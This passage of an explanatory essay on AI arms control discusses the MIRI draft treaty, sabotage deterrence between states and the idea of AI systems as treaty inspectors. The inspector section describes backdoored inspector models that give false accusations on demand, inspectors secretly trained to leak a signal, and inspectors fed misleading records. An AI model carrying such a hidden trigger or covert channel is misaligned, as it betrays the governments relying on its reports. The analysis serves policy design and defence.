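| IV | Members ban the largest training runs. American and Chinese inspectors must both approve smaller monitored ones in writing. |
| V | Within 120 days, members move all clusters larger than 16 H100s into declared sites, with an updated register every 90 days. |
| VI–VII | Members monitor new chips and check how operators use existing ones. |
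| VIII–IX | Members restrict research that would make general AI more capable or verification harder. Inspectors may interview researchers. |
| X | Whistleblowers can get asylum. Each country faces at most 20 short-notice "challenge inspections" a year. |
| XI–XII | Disputes can lead to sanctions and, as a last resort, to sabotage or military action. |
| XIII–XIV | The technical body tests models to see whether limits need changing. Members hold a review conference every three years. |
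| XV | A member may leave with 12 months' notice but must first give up or disable its large chip clusters. |

The most serious weakness is the council's voting rule. The council needs consensus to order a challenge inspection or find a violation, and its first two members are the United States and China, so either could block an inspection of itself. Under the better rule in the Chemical Weapons Convention, a challenge inspection goes ahead unless three quarters of that treaty's council vote to stop it, and neither the accuser nor the accused votes. A two-member council cannot copy this rule, but it could let each member order a limited number of inspections of the other without permission.

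Article X would also send everything the technical body learns, unfiltered, to the American and Chinese governments. Scher and colleagues are probably right to expect both to insist on making their own judgements, but the ten other members in the running example would then be showing their secrets to the two strongest AI powers. They might accept this for chip locations but would be much less willing to accept it for training code.

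The same two governments control amendments, while other members can only make recommendations. This fits the conjecture that the largest contributors get the most control, and it keeps decisions fast when the technology changes. The head of the technical body can immediately change some limits for 30 days if delay would be dangerous. But if the two governments on the council quarrel over Taiwan or trade, nobody else can make those changes permanent.

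The research restrictions address falling compute requirements, which would otherwise force constant cuts to the cap. Scher and colleagues estimate that leading AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps hundreds are critical to frontier development. Inspectors could interview a group of that size, but they could not track the millions of people with basic AI skills, a few of whom might make a breakthrough on ordinary hardware. Many democracies would also resist the restrictions' limits on scientific freedom.

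Article XV relies most on a government's cooperation just after that government has decided to stop cooperating. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that sanctions did not stop North Korea from developing nuclear weapons after it left the Non-Proliferation Treaty. They suggest stronger options, including switches that let the United States and China permanently disable each other's clusters. These switches would give both countries a strong reason to stay in the agreement, but a hacker or a hostile government could also use them without cause.

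A wider objection to starting with such a demanding treaty concerns the argument of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the 2025 book whose warning the MIRI draft starts from. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) finds that the book develops its case that superintelligence is dangerous much more fully than its case that a treaty is the best remedy and that governments need it now. Scher and colleagues themselves say that the political will does not exist, and propose building up to the full agreement in stages.

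### Threatening sabotage instead

Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed another route to restraint in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), arguing that a state trying to dominate others through AI should expect its rivals to sabotage the project. Sabotage might escalate from spying and covert hacking to bombing data centres. They called the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, by analogy with nuclear deterrence.

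The threat of sabotage needs no treaty, inspectorate or agreed penalty. It also addresses a case that treaties handle badly, in which a government expects to gain so much from one violation that it does not fear later sanctions. Sabotage could prevent the government from making that gain.

Critics, including analysts at RAND, have questioned whether the threat would work. A rival might not discover the project in time, and nobody has agreed what level of progress would justify an attack. Even successful sabotage might cause only a short delay. The Stuxnet cyberattack destroyed many of Iran's uranium centrifuges in 2010, but Israel and the United States still thought it necessary to bomb Iranian nuclear sites in 2025. Bombing a data centre in a country with nuclear weapons would be far more dangerous.

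The risk of a mistaken attack also grows with the number of states, because each decides for itself when to attack. If each has a 1 per cent chance a year of attacking by mistake, the chance of at least one mistaken attack is 2 per cent with two states and 11 per cent with twelve. Such an attack could start a war over a false alarm that an inspectorate might have resolved in a week.

Hendrycks and colleagues can reply that states already have the means to sabotage one another, whether or not they sign an agreement. They recommend making the standoff safer by clarifying how it would escalate, building data centres away from cities and improving inspections. Under Article XII of the MIRI draft, members may similarly use sabotage or force as a last resort, and the other members are asked not to retaliate.

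Verification and sabotage conflict in one respect. Inspectors want chips in a few declared places, while a state that fears attack wants to scatter and hide them. The more governments rely on sabotage, the harder verification becomes. Sabotage may therefore deter the worst violations of an agreement between two great powers, but relying on it instead of an agreement is dangerous.

### AI systems as inspectors

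Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang also suggested that AI systems could verify compliance without revealing a project's code. An AI inspector could run on sealed computers that both sides guard. It would read the operator's code and records, then report only that the project complied, that it did not, or that the result was inconclusive. Both sides would then erase the inspector and everything it had read, whereas a human inspector would remember what they had read.

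A weekly report with three possible answers can carry at most 82 bits of information a year, about as much as ten characters of text. That is far too little to steal a model, but it could still reveal one important fact, such as whether a military project existed, if someone had secretly trained the inspector to signal it.

AI inspectors would also make it easier to monitor many companies, because copies of one system could inspect fifty at once. An inspectorate that relied on people would have to outbid those companies for scarce engineers. But the copies would share the same weaknesses, so a method of deceiving one would probably work on the rest.

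The inspected government would rely mainly on the sealed computers to protect its secrets, so it could tolerate an inspector built by its rival. The rival would rely on the inspector's judgement, so it would want to supply the model itself. This suggests an exchange in which the United States and China each supply the model that inspects the other's projects.

It may be impossible to check a model that someone else supplied for hidden weaknesses. In 2022 Shafi Goldwasser and colleagues proved, under standard cryptographic assumptions, that whoever trains a machine-learning classifier can plant a weakness that no efficient test will find. A hostile supplier could use such a weakness to make the model produce a false accusation on demand. Any accusation the model produces should therefore be investigated further before a penalty is imposed.

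The inspected party controls what an AI inspector reads and could fill its records with misleading material. A more capable inspector might be harder to fool, but governments would have to worry more about its own aims, especially if it enforced limits on AI. Older models might be safer for routine record checks, with people deciding anything unclear. No arms-control treaty yet relies on an AI inspector, so governments should test the idea where a mistake would do little harm.

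### Two states, twelve states and fifty companies

The running example began with two states that capped training, each with a few companies to supervise. For them, a short agreement with automatic cuts and a right to inspect each other would probably work better than a large institution. Each would need a domestic law that let it stop a training run. Neither could force the other to comply, so the agreement would depend on the harm each expected if it collapsed, including possible sabotage.

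When ten more states become capable of such runs, the founders could admit them in order of capability and offer chips and services in return. A common inspectorate would replace most of the checking that the 12 states would otherwise do in 66 pairs. If each state had a 2 per cent chance of a false alarm in a given year, the chance of at least one among the 12 would be about 22 per cent. Requiring a second independent source with the same false-alarm rate to confirm each alarm would cut that to about 0.5 per cent.

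Fifty companies would add much more work, but national regulators could do most of it. If the same error rates applied to each company, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year would be 64 per cent, or 2 per cent if each alarm had to be confirmed.

| Stage | Most useful designs | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| Two states | Mutual inspections, national laws, short terms with automatic cuts | Neither can compel the other |
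| Twelve states | Staged entry, conditional access to chips, a common inspectorate, automatic penalties | States with their own chips or a powerful protector |
| Fifty companies | National licences, evaluators inside companies, whistleblowers, AI checks of records | Small runs, better training methods and published models |

Together, these designs cover states that import chips and companies that train in large data centres. They are much weaker against a state that makes its own chips, because it is little threatened by a cut in supplies. They also depend on the founders enforcing the rules against their friends, which Russia declined to do when inspectors found that Syria had used chemical weapons.

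Open-weight models are the largest gap. Suppose one of the fifty companies publishes a model just before the cap takes effect, and two years later a small group learns to make it dangerous with a few rented chips. The group's government may be complying fully and still not know about it. Cloud providers could watch for suspicious customers and defenders could prepare for the likely attacks, but penalizing a state would not undo the model's release.
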